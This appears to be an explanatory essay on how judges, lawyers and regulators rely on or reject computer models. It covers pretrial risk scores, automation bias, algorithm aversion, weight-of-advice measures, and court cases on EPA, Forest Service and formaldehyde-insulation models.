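# How Lawyers and Judges Respond to Computer Models: Uncritical Trust, Outright Rejection and Moral Objection

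## What a model output is and how reliance on it is measured

Courts, lawyers and regulators rely on computer models for a good deal of their information. A judge setting bail may have a score for the defendant's risk of missing court. An environmental agency defends a pollution limit with a simulation of how the pollutant spreads, an expert witness gives a probability for a DNA match, and a lawyer drafts a brief with a chatbot. Scholars disagree about how well legal professionals handle this material. One long-standing complaint is that people without training in research methods either accept or reject a model's output entirely, and so seldom examine how it was produced. Wagner, Fisher and Pascual (2010), in *Misunderstanding Models in Environmental and Public Health Regulation*, described both reactions in American environmental policy. They argued that policymakers treat models as "answer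 machines" that yield decisive facts, and that some may reject the models outright on learning that the facts are not decisive. Testing such a complaint requires a clear definition of a model and a way to measure how far a person relied on it.

### Five choices inside one score

A model is a formal, simplified representation of some part of the world. It uses chosen data, rules and assumptions to turn inputs into an estimate, a prediction or a piece of text. An assumption is a choice inside the model that the data do not settle. A 1983 working paper for the US National Research Council, which Wagner and colleagues quote, calls assumptions "deliberate choices in the face of scientific uncertainty". For instance, regulators seldom have human data on whether a chemical causes cancer, so they take a good study on rats and apply the result to people using a rule that the rat data do not determine.

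An invented example shows where such choices come in. A county wants a score to help its judges decide whom to release before trial. Its analysts choose to predict whether a defendant will miss a court date within a year. They use the records of 10,000 defendants whom the county released between 2018 and 2022, and select three inputs: age, earlier missed court dates, and whether another charge is pending. Their formula gives two points for each earlier missed date, up to a maximum of four points, plus one point for a pending charge and one for being under 23. They set the cut-off at four points and label anyone at or above it "high risk".

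A 22-year-old now comes before the court with one missed date behind him and another charge pending. He gets 2 + 1 + 1 = 4 points, which makes him high risk. In the county's records 30 of every 100 people with four points missed a date, so most people with his label and his score turned up. Each of the five choices could have gone another way:

| Choice | What the county did | What it could have done | Result for the 22-year-old |
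|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome | Predict a missed court date | Predict a new conviction | The figure of 30 in 100 no longer describes him |
| Data | Use releases from 2018 to 2022 | Use only releases since the county began sending text reminders | Perhaps 20 in 100 with his score miss a date |
| Inputs | Age, missed dates, pending charge | Subtract a point for a steady job | 3 points if he has one: not high risk |
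| Formula | Add a point for anyone under 23 | Add a point for anyone under 21 | 3 points: not high risk |
| Cut-off | High risk from 4 points | High risk from 5 points | Not high risk |

Some of these decisions are partly technical, but the choice of outcome shapes everything after it. In *Man and Machine*, a review of research on risk assessment in criminal courts, Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026) point out that studies of these tools often measure reoffending by rearrest or reconviction, even though many crimes go unreported and the recorded number varies with police resources. They have more confidence in findings about missed court dates, which do not depend on policing in the same way. The county's data are also incomplete, because its analysts know what released defendants did but cannot know what jailed defendants would have done. If judges jailed people for reasons missing from the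 records, the released group is not a representative sample of everyone who will get a score.

Lowering the cut-off for the "high" risk label applies it to more people who would have returned to court, while raising it misses more people who will not return. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi call the choice of cut-off normative rather than empirical because no amount of data settles which mistake is worse, a question a defence lawyer could argue without knowing any statistics.

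Real scores contain choices of the same kind. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) studies a tool that Allegheny County in Pennsylvania introduced in August 2016 for the hotline staff who decide which reports of child neglect or abuse to investigate. The tool estimates the probability of two outcomes, a child's removal from home and a further report to the hotline, and converts each probability into a number from 1 to 20. Staff see the highest number that any child in the family gets on either outcome. If the removal score reaches 18, they need a supervisor's approval to close the case without an investigation. Showing the highest number rather than the average was a choice, as was setting the threshold at 18.

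Most risk tools now in use appear to rest on old actuarial statistics rather than advanced machine learning, according to Dyevre and Shahvaroughi. They found only one machine-learning system in use, at Pennsylvania's parole board. The Public Safety Assessment (PSA), a widely known American pretrial tool, uses nine factors. Its designers seem to have estimated the weights with logistic regression, a standard statistical method, and then rounded them to whole numbers so that court staff could add them up. COMPAS is a commercial tool whose owner publishes little about how it works, but judging by outside attempts to reconstruct it, it also seems close to a weighted sum. The formula behind a risk score is therefore usually simple enough for a lawyer to follow, contrary to the common picture of a black box, though it may be secret.

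These tools predict better than chance but far from perfectly. Researchers often measure this with the area under the curve (AUC), which is the probability that a randomly chosen person who later failed had a higher score than a randomly chosen person who did not. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than a coin toss, and 1 is a perfect ranking. One systematic review that Dyevre and Shahvaroughi cite found values between 0.64 and 0.73 for six pretrial tools. Simple accuracy, the share of correct predictions, misleads more easily because where fewer than 5% of people reoffend, a model that predicts nobody will reoffend is right more than 95% of the time.

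### The outputs and the legal tests they meet

Risk scores are one of four kinds of output that matter here. Regulatory simulations estimate, for example, how mercury travels from a power station to fish and then to children. Statistical evidence includes match probabilities, estimates of whether a chemical caused a disease, and analyses of pay in discrimination cases. The newest kind is text from language models, which are systems trained on large amounts of writing to produce answers, summaries and drafts. This text can include citations to sources that do not exist.

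The questions a lawyer should ask about a model depend partly on how it works. Wagner and colleagues distinguish mechanistic models from statistical ones, though they note that most models combine the two. A mechanistic model of chromium pollution simulates how the metal seeps through soil into groundwater. A statistical model fits an equation to measurements of chromium in soil and in groundwater. Because physical constants don't change, a mechanistic model can in theory support forecasts far into the future. A statistical model's equation stays accurate only while the relationship it describes is stable, and relationships in human affairs, such as the one between age and missed court dates, can change within a few years.

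American law examines these outputs at different points and with very different strictness. Expert testimony must be ruled admissible before a jury hears it. In *Frye v. United States* (1923), a federal appeals court held that a scientific technique must have gained general acceptance in its field. The Supreme Court replaced that test for the federal courts in *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals* (1993). Under *Daubert*, the trial judge decides whether the expert's method is reliable and relevant to the facts of the case. The judge may consider whether the method has been tested and peer reviewed, how often it produces errors, what standards govern its use, and how widely the field accepts it. Most states now use *Daubert* or a similar test, but some, including New York and Illinois, keep *Frye*. Under both tests the judge must either admit or exclude the testimony, and some scholars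 think this choice is a bad fit for models.

Simulations behind regulations usually reach judges instead through lawsuits that companies or campaign groups bring over federal rules. The court reviews the agency's decision under the Administrative Procedure Act of 1946 and sets it aside if it is "arbitrary" or "capricious". Courts defer to the agency on technical questions, which means they accept its judgment unless it is unreasonable. In 1983 the Supreme Court told them to be especially deferential about predictions at the frontiers of science. In *Loper Bright v. Raimondo* (2024) the Court ended deference to agencies' readings of unclear statutes, but that ruling concerned questions of law and left the review of technical findings largely unchanged.

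Risk scores used at bail and sentencing are the least tightly controlled. The Federal Rules of Evidence mostly do not apply at these hearings, so a score can reach a federal judge without a *Daubert* review. The judge then decides how much weight to give it. A sentencing judge ordinarily considers just punishment and deterrence as well as risk, so she may depart from a score even if she fully believes it. Language-model text mostly reaches the court in lawyers' filings, which also face no admissibility test. The lawyer who signs a filing is responsible for it, and the opponent or the judge may or may not check its citations.

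### Automation bias, algorithm aversion and calibrated reliance

Automation bias means following an automated output, or failing to act because it gave no warning, when other available information should have led to a different decision. Psychologists call the first an error of commission and the second an error of omission. In *Automation bias in electronic prescribing* (Lyell, Magrabi and colleagues, 2017), 120 medical students prescribed drugs for fictional patients, with a standard drug reference one click away. The experimenters warned them that the software's alerts were occasionally wrong. The students still left out a safe medicine in 64.3% of scenarios when the software raised a false alarm about it, compared with 7.4% when error-checking was switched off.

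*What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* (2026) separates a weak form of automation bias, in which people do not consult contrary evidence within easy reach, from a strong form, in which they know of the evidence and follow the system anyway. A judge would show the weak form if she released a defendant because of a low risk score without opening the police report describing his threats to a witness. A second judge might read the report, decide the threats are old and empty, follow the score, and learn a month later that the defendant attacked the witness. She seems to show the strong form, but she was biased only if the report should have changed her mind given what she knew at the time, and the attack does not show whether it should have. If a low score means a 10% risk, about one in ten such releases will go wrong even when no judge has made a mistake.

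The European Union's AI Act explicitly mentions automation bias, which it describes as a tendency of "automatically relying or over-relying" on a system's output. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, doubt that a single decision would often be enough to prove it. Psychologists need many data points and a known right answer to establish a bias. For a judicial decision, they argue, no right answer exists apart from legal procedure, and the only way to check the result of one procedure is through another. This seems a little strong for bail, where courts can observe whether a defendant returns, but it is hard to dispute for sentencing.

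Algorithm aversion is the opposite tendency, to prefer human judgment to an algorithm's even when the algorithm is known to be more accurate, often after seeing it err. Suppose a judge releases twenty people with low scores, two of them abscond, and she stops using the tool. If she knows that four in twenty abscond when she decides without the tool, she is averse. Most judges will have no such figure to compare, and an observer cannot easily tell whether a judge who drops the tool without one is averse or is learning sensibly from the little evidence she has. A judge who overrides a score because the law requires her to weigh something the score leaves out is not averse. De-Arteaga and colleagues make a similar point about hotline staff, who may trust a tool's estimate of risk and still decide that risk is not what matters most in a case.

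The kind of task probably affects how people rely on a model. According to De-Arteaga and colleagues, much of the research on automation bias comes from cockpits, hospitals and control rooms, where there is a fact that a person could in principle find out. Research on aversion has mostly used forecasts of what people will do, where every forecaster is sometimes wrong. Bail decisions also rely on such forecasts, so findings about pilots may not apply to judges.

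Calibrated reliance means following an output to the degree that its accuracy in the case at hand warrants. Romeo and Conti (2025), in *Exploring automation bias in human–AI collaboration*, a review of 35 studies, treat over-reliance and under-reliance as opposite failures of calibration. How often a person follows a tool does not show whether her reliance is calibrated. A judge who follows a score in every case is well calibrated if the score predicts better than she does and she has no further relevant information, even though she looks uncritical. A colleague who follows it in seven cases out of ten, and departs from it in the other three only because of her mood, is less well calibrated, even though she looks more independent.

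Researchers were able to observe something close to calibration in the field because of a technical fault in Allegheny County's tool, which sometimes miscalculated its inputs and displayed the wrong score. De-Arteaga and colleagues found that staff were less likely to follow a recommendation when the displayed score misestimated the risk, even when overriding it required a supervisor's approval. Experienced staff could therefore tell better outputs from worse ones without anyone pointing out the fault. However, the errors were often mild and staff had other records to look at, so the finding does not mean that people can catch any mistake.

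### Weight of advice

Laboratory researchers measure reliance more directly. They ask for a first estimate, show the advice, and ask again. The weight of advice is the share of the distance to the advice that the person then moves:

weight of advice = (revised estimate − first estimate) ÷ (advice − first estimate)

A judge who first puts a defendant's risk at 40%, sees a model's estimate of 70% and revises hers to 55% gives the model's advice a weight of (55 − 40) ÷ (70 − 40) = 15 ÷ 30 = 0.5. A weight of 0 means that she ignored the advice, and 1 means that she adopted it. The weight is undefined when the advice matches her first estimate, because the calculation would then divide by zero.

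The average weight given to advice can hide whether the all-or-nothing complaint is true. If ten judges start at 40%, see advice of 70% and all move to 55%, their average weight is 0.5. The average is also 0.5 if five stay at 40% and five move to 70%. The complaint is true only in the second case, but readers of a paper that reports only the mean could not tell which case occurred.

The weights people give to advice typically have three peaks: some people ignore the advice, some adopt it and some compromise. *Decline, Adopt, or Compromise* (Himmelstein and Budescu, 2022) credits this finding to Soll and Larrick and reports the same three peaks in each of the studies it reanalyses, none of which were about lawyers. It also notes that the average weight in advice studies is commonly between 0.2 and 0.3, which researchers have read as a general habit of clinging to one's own opinion. The people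 who ignore advice entirely, giving it a weight of zero, are much of the reason the average is so low. A split among judges would therefore suggest something peculiar to legal minds or legal training only if judges split more sharply than other people do on the same task.

Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Follow AI Advice?*, gave 400 South Korean employees a hypothetical pension to invest, then showed each of them one of two AI-generated portfolios, one aggressive and one conservative. Of the participants, 81% changed their allocation. Nearly all of those moved towards the advice, on average about halfway. If the others are counted as zero, the average weight on the advice falls to roughly 0.4. Because the researchers assigned the portfolios at random, they could also measure influence without relying on participants' first allocations, which people might have revised on a second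 look anyway. The two groups' final allocations differed by about 37% as much as the portfolios they had seen. Choi and colleagues conclude that the influence of AI advice is poorly described as a choice between accepting and rejecting it.

Such results are hard to apply to courts for two reasons. The first is that many judicial decisions are yes or no. The judge in the earlier example, who moved from 40% to 55%, will detain the defendant if her threshold is 50%, and an observer will think she adopted the model's view. If her threshold is 60%, she will release him and seem to have rejected it. She gave the model half weight in both cases. Judges can therefore appear, from a record of releases and detentions, to accept or reject a model entirely when they gave it partial weight.

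The order of events also differs, because some experiments make a judge commit to a number before she sees the score, whereas she would normally find the score in the file before forming any view. Soll and Mannes (2011), in *Judgmental aggregation strategies depend on whether the self is involved*, found that people often ignored advice when revising their own estimate but averaged when combining the estimates of others. Experiments that ask for the judge's number first may therefore understate the score's influence.

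### Why agreement does not prove reliance

Field researchers rarely have a first estimate to work with. They usually have an agreement rate, the share of cases in which the judge's decision matched the tool's recommendation, and its complement, the override rate, the share in which the decision departed from the recommendation. Suppose that judges agree with a tool in 70% of cases, the rate Dyevre and Shahvaroughi report from the first randomised field trial of a risk score, in Wisconsin. Suppose too that judges who never saw the tool would have made the matching decision in 68% of cases, an invented figure. The tool then accounts for a net two percentage points of agreement.

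A baseline that high is unsurprising. If a tool recommends release for 80% of defendants and judges independently release 80%, they will agree on release in 64% of cases (0.8 × 0.8) and on detention in 4% (0.2 × 0.2), for a total of 68%. Real judges would agree with the tool more often because they consider some of the same facts, such as repeated missed court dates.

The prescribing experiment shows how much a comparison condition can change the interpretation of an error rate. Lyell and colleagues found that the students missed a dangerous prescription in 77.8% of scenarios when the software failed to flag it. The same students missed it in 49.1% of scenarios when the software did no error-checking at all, so the faulty checking accounts for about 29 of the 78 percentage points. That is a large effect, but well short of the near-total dependence on alerts that the 77.8% rate suggests on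 its own.

The change in agreement can also understate a tool's effect. A net rise of two percentage points could occur if the tool moved 10% of decisions towards its recommendations while irritated or sceptical judges moved another 8% away from them. The tool would then have changed the outcome for nearly one defendant in five.

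## The view that lawyers and judges trust models too much

Critics who say that lawyers and judges trust models too much rely mostly on court opinions rather than agreement rates. Unlike a record of releases and detentions, an opinion has to include the judge's reasons for following the model. Wagner and colleagues offer the fullest version of this criticism, which they extend to members of Congress and agency officials.

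### One expectation, two mistakes

They start from the premise that a legal analyst expects a model to be a neutral description of reality that will settle a factual question, such as how much sulphur dioxide a power station can emit before the air in the next town exceeds the legal limit. Anyone who expects this will see uncertainty as a defect, while modellers see it as a normal feature of their work that they need to explain.

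The analyst's response depends on whether she looks inside the model. Wagner and colleagues think she is more likely not to look and to rely too heavily on the model's result. She sees the single figure she expected, often given to five significant digits, and nothing prompts her to ask about the assumptions behind it. Sometimes, though, an opposing lawyer or her own curiosity leads her to look, and she finds that the modellers had to guess at wind patterns or apply results from rats to people. She considers each of these choices a fault. Every model involves some, so no model she examines can meet her standard, and she rejects it entirely.

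The same analyst could therefore accept a poor model without examining it and reject a good one after examining it. If this account is right, whether a model survives in court should depend more on how much its users disclose than on how good it is, and an agency would do best to say little about the model's assumptions. Court decisions offer a way to check this prediction.

Wagner and colleagues attribute the expectation partly to ignorance and partly to American law, which often demands answers. Under the Clean Water Act, modellers have to find the precise cut in pollution that will bring a river up to standard, and officials then divide that cut among the polluters. In a 1980 case about benzene in workplaces, the leading opinion in the Supreme Court required the regulator to establish a "significant risk" before acting, which in practice meant producing a model. Agencies have adapted to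 such demands. The National Research Council criticised the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) for publishing risk estimates as single numbers without a range of error. Judges who are given only a single number cannot see the uncertainty that critics accuse them of ignoring.

Treating a model's output as final causes problems even when the number is about right. Modellers like to run several models with different assumptions, because any single model will leave something out, but officials who expect one correct model may dismiss the alternatives. Agencies also have a reason to keep outdated models. Once a rule is final, the model behind it is generally safe from challenge, whereas revising the model can expose the agency to new public comments and lawsuits.

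Wagner and colleagues accept that officials and judges sometimes handle models very well. They describe their examples as the most common and most preventable errors. Such examples can show how a mistake happens, but estimating how often it happens requires other evidence.

### Thirty years of challenges to EPA models

Much of that evidence comes from an earlier review that Wendy Wagner also co-wrote, *Legal Aspects of the Regulatory Use of Environmental Modeling* (McGarity and Wagner, 2003). It examined about thirty years of lawsuits over EPA rules, but left out economic models and, with few exceptions, other agencies' models. The 2010 paper describes the result as nearly complete deference to EPA's models.

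Companies that attacked the data in a model rarely won, and some of the rulings were very generous to EPA. In one case EPA had limited small refineries to 1.10 grams of lead per gallon of leaded petrol. The judges agreed that it had not adequately explained the health grounds for choosing that number, but they found an explanation elsewhere in the record and upheld the limit. In another case EPA had added chemicals to a public list of toxic releases, based partly on old and poorly explained Russian studies. The court allowed this, in part because later research had not contradicted the studies.

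However, in the cases the review describes, judges often worked through technical objections at length before concluding that the experts disagreed and that the choice belonged to EPA. Challengers typically disputed almost every technical detail. McGarity and Wagner also draw a more qualified rule from the cases than the later summary of it. They find that courts defer as long as the agency explains its choices, especially the disputed ones, and that EPA's defeats almost always followed vague replies to well-documented criticism.

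They also found that even mainstream judges tend not to defer to the agency in two kinds of challenge. If a company shows that a general model fails for its own plant, location or substance, the court makes the agency justify using the model in that case, as when EPA applied an air-pollution model to a chemical that is solid at room temperature. A surprising number of judges also second-guess the policy assumptions in models of health risk. McGarity and Wagner sort the cases by type of objection and describe the usual result, but they do not calculate how often EPA won, so their review does not show how complete the deference was.

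These findings count against the answer-machine account. If judges treated every assumption as a fault, disclosing assumptions would hurt an agency, but in most of these cases it helped. McGarity and Wagner say that judges know models simplify reality. They also describe some outlying decisions in which judges demanded an unrealistic amount of scientific support and so penalised EPA for being open about uncertainty. They argue that EPA has at times responded by concealing weaknesses, and then lost before more typical judges because it had explained too little. The account therefore seems to fit a minority of judges, and some behaviour of agencies that fear them, better than it fits the typical judge.

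The record for forestry looks more one-sided. In 2008, the law professor Robert Glicksman published a study of the models that the US Forest Service uses to manage national forests. According to Wagner and colleagues, he could find only one reported case in which a court struck down a Forest Service model, although several other challenges looked strong enough to deserve closer attention. In one of these, an appeals court accepted a model of travel patterns in a wilderness area, noting that the agency had developed it over nearly two decades and that judges may not second-guess an agency's methods in its own field. A model's age is weak evidence of its accuracy, so this case is a fair example of the excessive trust that critics describe.

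Even the Forest Service could not count on courts to defer to it if it hid a model's flaws. In a 2005 case that Glicksman describes, the agency had relied heavily on a model of how logging washes sediment into streams. It knew the model had shortcomings but did not disclose them until opponents appealed its decision. An appeals court ruled against the agency for withholding them.

### What one judge checked

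A dispute over logging in the Black Hills of South Dakota shows in more detail what a deferential court asks for. In 1992 the Forest Service approved two timber sales covering about 3,200 acres. One of the tools it used to predict the effect on wildlife was a computer model called HABCAP. The operator enters the species, the number of acres, and the vegetation's type and stage of growth, and HABCAP calculates how well the land meets that species' needs for cover and food.

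The Sierra Club, an environmental group, sued and objected that HABCAP used data for a region covering Wyoming, Colorado and South Dakota instead of data from the site. Its expert added that the results could not be reliable because the model left out slope, soil, rainfall and temperature.

Judge Battey (1993) ruled for the agency in *Sierra Club v. US Forest Service*. He held that an agency may use a computer model if it discloses the model's data and assumptions, allows and considers public comment, and makes the final decision itself, and he found that the Forest Service had done all of this. An agency can meet these conditions with a model that predicts badly, since none of them concerns accuracy.

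Battey understood how HABCAP worked. He set out its main assumptions, such as that the food on a piece of land determines how many animals it can carry, and that good food can partly make up for poor cover. He listed factors that the model left out, according to the agency's own user manual, including topography, competition between animals and the way habitat is spread across the land. He also noted that HABCAP was one of seven tools in the agency's assessment of plants and animals, and that the agency had also used wildlife surveys. He gave a sensible reply to the complaint about regional data. He reasoned that because the operator enters the local vegetation types, the result would closely fit the site unless she entered the wrong ones.

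He did not ask whether she had entered the right ones. On slope, soil and rainfall, he pointed out that some of the model's vegetation categories, such as "wet meadow", partly reflect water and altitude, and that the manual described the model's limits on topography. He did not ask whether the predictions for deer or goshawks would change if the model took these conditions into account, or how well its past predictions had matched later animal counts.

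The most serious gap concerned the Sierra Club's main complaint, that the sales would fragment the forest by breaking habitat into small, isolated pieces. A model that leaves out how habitat is spread across the land cannot measure fragmentation, however good its data. Battey had other reasons for thinking the harm would be small, such as the agency's plan to close or remove some roads. But he treated disclosure of the model's limitation as if it resolved the problem.

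The Sierra Club may have made this easy for him. According to his summary, the group's expert listed what the model left out but did not show how much any omission would change the result. McGarity and Wagner found that courts typically uphold a model when challengers argue only that it could be more accurate.

The condition that the agency must make the final decision is hard to verify from a court file. In a general memorandum on managing deer and elk in the same forest, the US Forest Service proposed new descriptions of good habitat, partly to reduce its biologists' reliance on HABCAP thresholds as "a primary decision-making tool". The memorandum does not prove that HABCAP decided these two sales, but it does suggest that officials can keep the formal power to decide and still rely heavily on a model's results.

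### Why numbers might persuade

Some legal scholars offer psychological reasons why a judge who can recite a model's limitations might still give it too much weight. One is that numbers look objective. Glicksman warns that modellers can hide value judgments behind what he calls a façade of technical objectivity. Suppose toxicologists know a chemical causes cancer at high doses but have no data on low doses. They can assume that no dose is safe, which favours protecting health, or that doses below the lowest one known to cause harm are safe, which spares industry some costs. Either assumption produces a precise-looking number, and a judge who sees only that number will not know that the modeller chose between assumptions. Glicksman does not think this makes models worse than other kinds of reasoning. He argues that if the modeller discloses the formula, outsiders may find its assumptions easier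 to examine than those behind a scientific analogy.

Numbers are also easy to defend. Holly Doremus, a legal scholar quoted by Glicksman, argues that when a statute requires decisions based on science, agencies must defend those decisions on scientific grounds even if cost or politics played a part. Even a hint that an agency openly considered such factors can make a court more likely to reverse the decision. Officials therefore have good reason to present a choice as the result of a model, and a judge who upholds it can cite the agency's expertise without defending a view of her own.

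The same reasoning applies to risk scores. A judge who detains a defendant with a high score can point to the score if anyone complains. If she releases him and he attacks someone, critics can cite the score against her. The score may also act as an anchor, a first number that pulls her later estimate towards it even when she tries to think independently.

A judge can use a score for protection from blame without believing it. Newspapers report the crimes of released defendants, but hardly anyone notices a harmless person in jail, so a judge who wants to avoid blame should follow high scores more readily than low ones. On the answer-machine account, judges trust the numbers and should follow high and low scores about equally. Judicial opinions about forests and pollutants cannot show which explanation is more often right, since judges do not write that they were afraid of blame or that an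 anchor misled them.

### Deference or bias?

The main weakness of the argument from court opinions is that a judge can uphold a model without trusting it. A judge reviewing a federal rule may uphold the agency's choice of model as reasonable even if she thinks another model is better. Congress gave the policy decision to the agency, and judges, unlike the executive branch, are not directly accountable to the public for policy. Jason Czarnezki, a law professor whom Wagner and colleagues cite, concluded from a sample of environmental cases that courts are well aware of their own limitations on scientific questions. In an early dispute over leaded petrol, a federal appeals court wrote that any model simplifies the real world and that the court would look for signs that the agency knew the model's limits.

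Critics can reasonably reply that a division of labour works only if somebody else checks the model's assumptions. McGarity and Wagner report that courts rarely make agencies send a model for peer review unless a statute requires it. If judges leave the assumptions to the agency, and the agency knows judges will not look closely, perhaps nobody examines them. Each judge's deference could then be reasonable even if the legal system as a whole trusts models too much.

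Published cases are also a selected sample. For example, an agency might propose 100 models, 20 of which have a serious flaw, and repair or drop 16 of the flawed ones after public comments. Companies might then sue over 40 of the other 84, including all four that are still flawed. A court that catches every flaw would strike down those four models and uphold the other 36, so the agency would win 90% of the cases. The agency would win just as often in a court that struck down every tenth model without reviewing any of them.

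Agencies sometimes fix mistakes before a court rules on them. When challengers found an arithmetical error in EPA's water standard for PCBs, a group of industrial chemicals, the agency asked to withdraw the calculation before the judges heard the case. Bad models can also escape review, because courts' strong reputation for deferring to agencies discourages lawsuits that deserve to succeed. It is therefore unclear whether decided cases overstate or understate judges' trust in models, and the finding that the Forest Service lost once is hard to interpret without knowing how many of its challenged models deserved to lose.

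This evidence is also hard to extend from regulation to the criminal courts. A judge setting bail is making her own decision, not reviewing an agency's, so she cannot justify following a bad score by saying that Congress left the choice to someone else. Judges' deference to EPA is therefore poor evidence of how they would treat a score. Wagner and colleagues suggest that American regulation may be a worst case, because officials in that legal culture are expected to follow any model that counts as legitimate.

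Comparisons would help to separate deference from bias. Researchers could check whether judges uphold technical decisions just as often when agencies reached them without a model. If so, judges are deferring to the agency and the model adds nothing. Researchers could also check whether judges examine models more closely when the law tells them to, as they would if their deference reflected a considered division of labour. Some statutes require "substantial evidence" for a rule, and McGarity and Wagner cite an appeals court that read this as an instruction to scrutinise the agency more strictly. But in the case they discuss in most detail, the statute also required the agency to weigh costs against benefits, and either requirement could explain the court's strictness.

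An experiment could give a clearer answer. Researchers would write a case file in which an agency's prediction contains a known flaw, then tell half the judges that the prediction came from a computer model and half that it came from an expert's memo. Each judge would give a ruling and, separately, a private estimate of how likely the prediction was to be right. Judges who upheld the agency's rule while doubting the prediction would be deferring to the agency. If the judges who were told the prediction came from a model rated it as more reliable than the others did, that would show a bias in favour of models.

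## The view that lawyers and judges dismiss models too readily

Other scholars worry more that people refuse to use good models. In *Robophobia*, Woods argues that people, including lawyers and judges, hold algorithms to standards they would not apply to a human doing the same job. His examples include driverless cars and bail scores. In each case, he wants policymakers to ask whether the algorithm does the job better than the present method, rather than whether it has flaws.

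Suppose a bail score wrongly labels 20 of every 100 harmless defendants as dangerous, but judges working without it wrongly detain 30. Dropping the score because of its errors would then put ten more harmless people in jail for every 100. Wagner and colleagues attribute outright rejection to disappointment that a model is not decisive. Woods thinks it comes from a broader distrust of machines.

### Higher standards for machines

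Woods finds double standards about procedure as well as performance. Judges regularly issue summary orders, which decide a matter without giving reasons, and even critics of the practice do not insist that every ruling come with an opinion. Many commentators nevertheless want full explanations of algorithmic decisions. Woods welcomes transparency but points out that the alternative to an opaque algorithm may be a judge whose stated reasons are not her real ones.

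Some of Woods's evidence directly concerns legal professionals. In one survey he cites, judges assigned more responsibility to a self-driving car than to a human-driven one for exactly the same conduct, and awarded the injured person more money. In another, only 31.1% of practising lawyers used technology-assisted review, software that picks out the documents likely to matter in a lawsuit, in all or most of their cases. Woods says that the software does this better than lawyers in large collections and that courts permit it. The low figure is weaker evidence of prejudice than he suggests. Some cases may have too few documents to justify the software, and he quotes a judge who says lawyers give up on it because their opponents demand so much verification.

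He also counts *State v. Loomis* as a sign of scepticism. There, the Wisconsin Supreme Court let judges consult COMPAS risk scores as long as the scores were not the deciding factor. This looks more like giving a model partial weight than rejecting it.

Woods's test is sensible but hard to apply. He compares Tesla's reported rate of one crash for every 3.34 million miles driven with its semi-autonomous features on with the rate for American cars in general, about one every 492,000 miles, and concludes that the Teslas crash about a seventh as often. But drivers choose when to switch the features on, probably on easier roads, so the figures do not measure how the software would do on the journeys people drive themselves. Bail scores raise the same difficulty, because courts never learn what jailed defendants would have done if released.

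He goes further and proposes that courts use bail algorithms unless someone makes a compelling due process argument against them. He would even accept some algorithms that are worse than people, provided that they will soon be much better. Accepting worse algorithms is hard to justify for current risk scores, because most are fixed formulas that do not improve with experience, and defendants jailed by mistake in the meantime would be harmed for somebody else's benefit.

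Woods concedes there are good reasons for caution. An algorithm can reduce errors overall and still harm a disadvantaged group, its owner can gain too much power, and people sometimes trust machines too much. He wants to correct both the bias in favor of machines and the bias against them, though he thinks legal scholars have neglected the bias against them.

### Losing faith after an error

Psychology experiments reported in 2015 by Berkeley Dietvorst and colleagues offer one explanation for why a visible failure can outweigh a good record. People were willing to rely on an algorithm until they saw it make mistakes. According to Woods's summary, they then lost almost all faith in it, but did not react the same way to human mistakes. This loss of faith is an error only if the person knows that human forecasters do worse.

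Later research casts doubt on the idea that people generally dislike algorithms. Woods cites experiments in which people followed an algorithm's advice more readily than a person's. Other studies found that people trusted an algorithm more if they had even slight control over it, and that workers in finance, who have long used models, were less averse to algorithms than other people were. Another series of studies suggests that some people choose a human because they hope for a near-perfect answer. They accept that the algorithm is better on average but doubt that its best forecast will match a human's best.

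Experts seem especially reluctant to use algorithms, but according to research that Woods quotes, they are less open to advice of any kind. A judge who ignores a risk score might also ignore a probation officer's advice.

### Formaldehyde and 240 rats

Court opinions offer a different kind of evidence, because judges who reject a model have to explain why. In 1982 the US Consumer Product Safety Commission banned urea-formaldehyde foam insulation in homes and schools. Installers pumped the foam into walls, where it hardened and gave off formaldehyde gas. The agency believed the gas irritated the eyes, nose and throat and could cause cancer. The Fifth Circuit, a federal appeals court, overturned the ban in *Gulf South Insulation v. United States Consumer Product Safety Commission* (1983), finding too little evidence to support it.

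The agency had estimated the cancer risk with a computer model called Global 79. It entered gas measurements from 1,164 insulated homes, which averaged 0.08 parts per million over the nine years after installation. It also entered the results of an experiment in which 240 rats breathed an average of 14.3 parts per million, nearly 180 times as much. After two years, 103 of the rats had nasal cancer. The model estimated that the extra risk to someone who spent 16 hours a day in an insulated home for nine years was between zero and 51 in a million (about 1 in 20,000).

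The insulation industry attacked two assumptions in particular. One was that a given concentration affects humans as much as rats. The other was that risk falls in proportion to the dose with no safe level, which implies that even ordinary air causes some cancer. The judges called both questionable in a footnote but did not rule on them, because they thought the data were already too poor.

Their best point concerned how the agency chose the homes. The agency wanted to know the risk in an average insulated home, but 827 of its 1,164 measurements came from homes whose occupants had complained. The court said the agency should have tested homes chosen at random. The Canadian government had shown this was possible by measuring 651 randomly selected insulated homes, which averaged 0.04 parts per million, against 0.034 in uninsulated ones. Canadian homes that people had inquired about averaged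 0.054. The apparent effect of the insulation was therefore more than three times as large in those homes as in the randomly selected ones (0.020 against 0.006). The agency replied that the Canadian study ignored the age of the foam, which gives off less gas over time. That criticism is fair, but it does not explain why the agency tested so few homes without complaints.

The court's criticism of the rat experiment is less convincing. The judges thought 240 rats too few for a precise estimate and said that 20 more or fewer cancers would have changed the predicted risk drastically, but they gave no calculation. In an experiment of this size, chance would usually move the count by no more than about 15 either way. If the predicted risk were simply proportional to the number of cancers, 20 more would raise it by about a fifth (123 ÷ 103 = 1.19). Global 79 was more complicated than that and may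 have been more sensitive to the count. But the extrapolation to a dose 180 times lower was probably a much larger source of uncertainty, and the judges left that question open.

The CPSC could have met part of the demand for more evidence. When it asked the court for a rehearing, it said that a New York University animal study closely matched the rat results. It also complained that the court had wrongly required precise estimates of cancer. Nobody could have supplied such estimates from human data, because at a risk of 51 in a million, researchers would need to follow about 200,000 exposed people to expect ten extra cancers. The judges recognized this difficulty when it counted against the industry, saying that studies of 10,000 workers, which had found no excess of cancer, were unlikely to detect so small a risk.

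In defence of the decision, the statute required "substantial evidence", which the court read as calling for closer scrutiny than usual, and a complete ban was a severe remedy. The evidence suggested that faulty installation caused most of the real health problems, and the industry had proposed a product standard to prevent it. The judges required the agency to predict the likelihood of harm "at least in general terms", not to be certain about every injury. But they also said that an estimate of "up to 51 in a million" gave them nothing to review, and it is hard to see how an agency could then honestly report a range that begins at zero.

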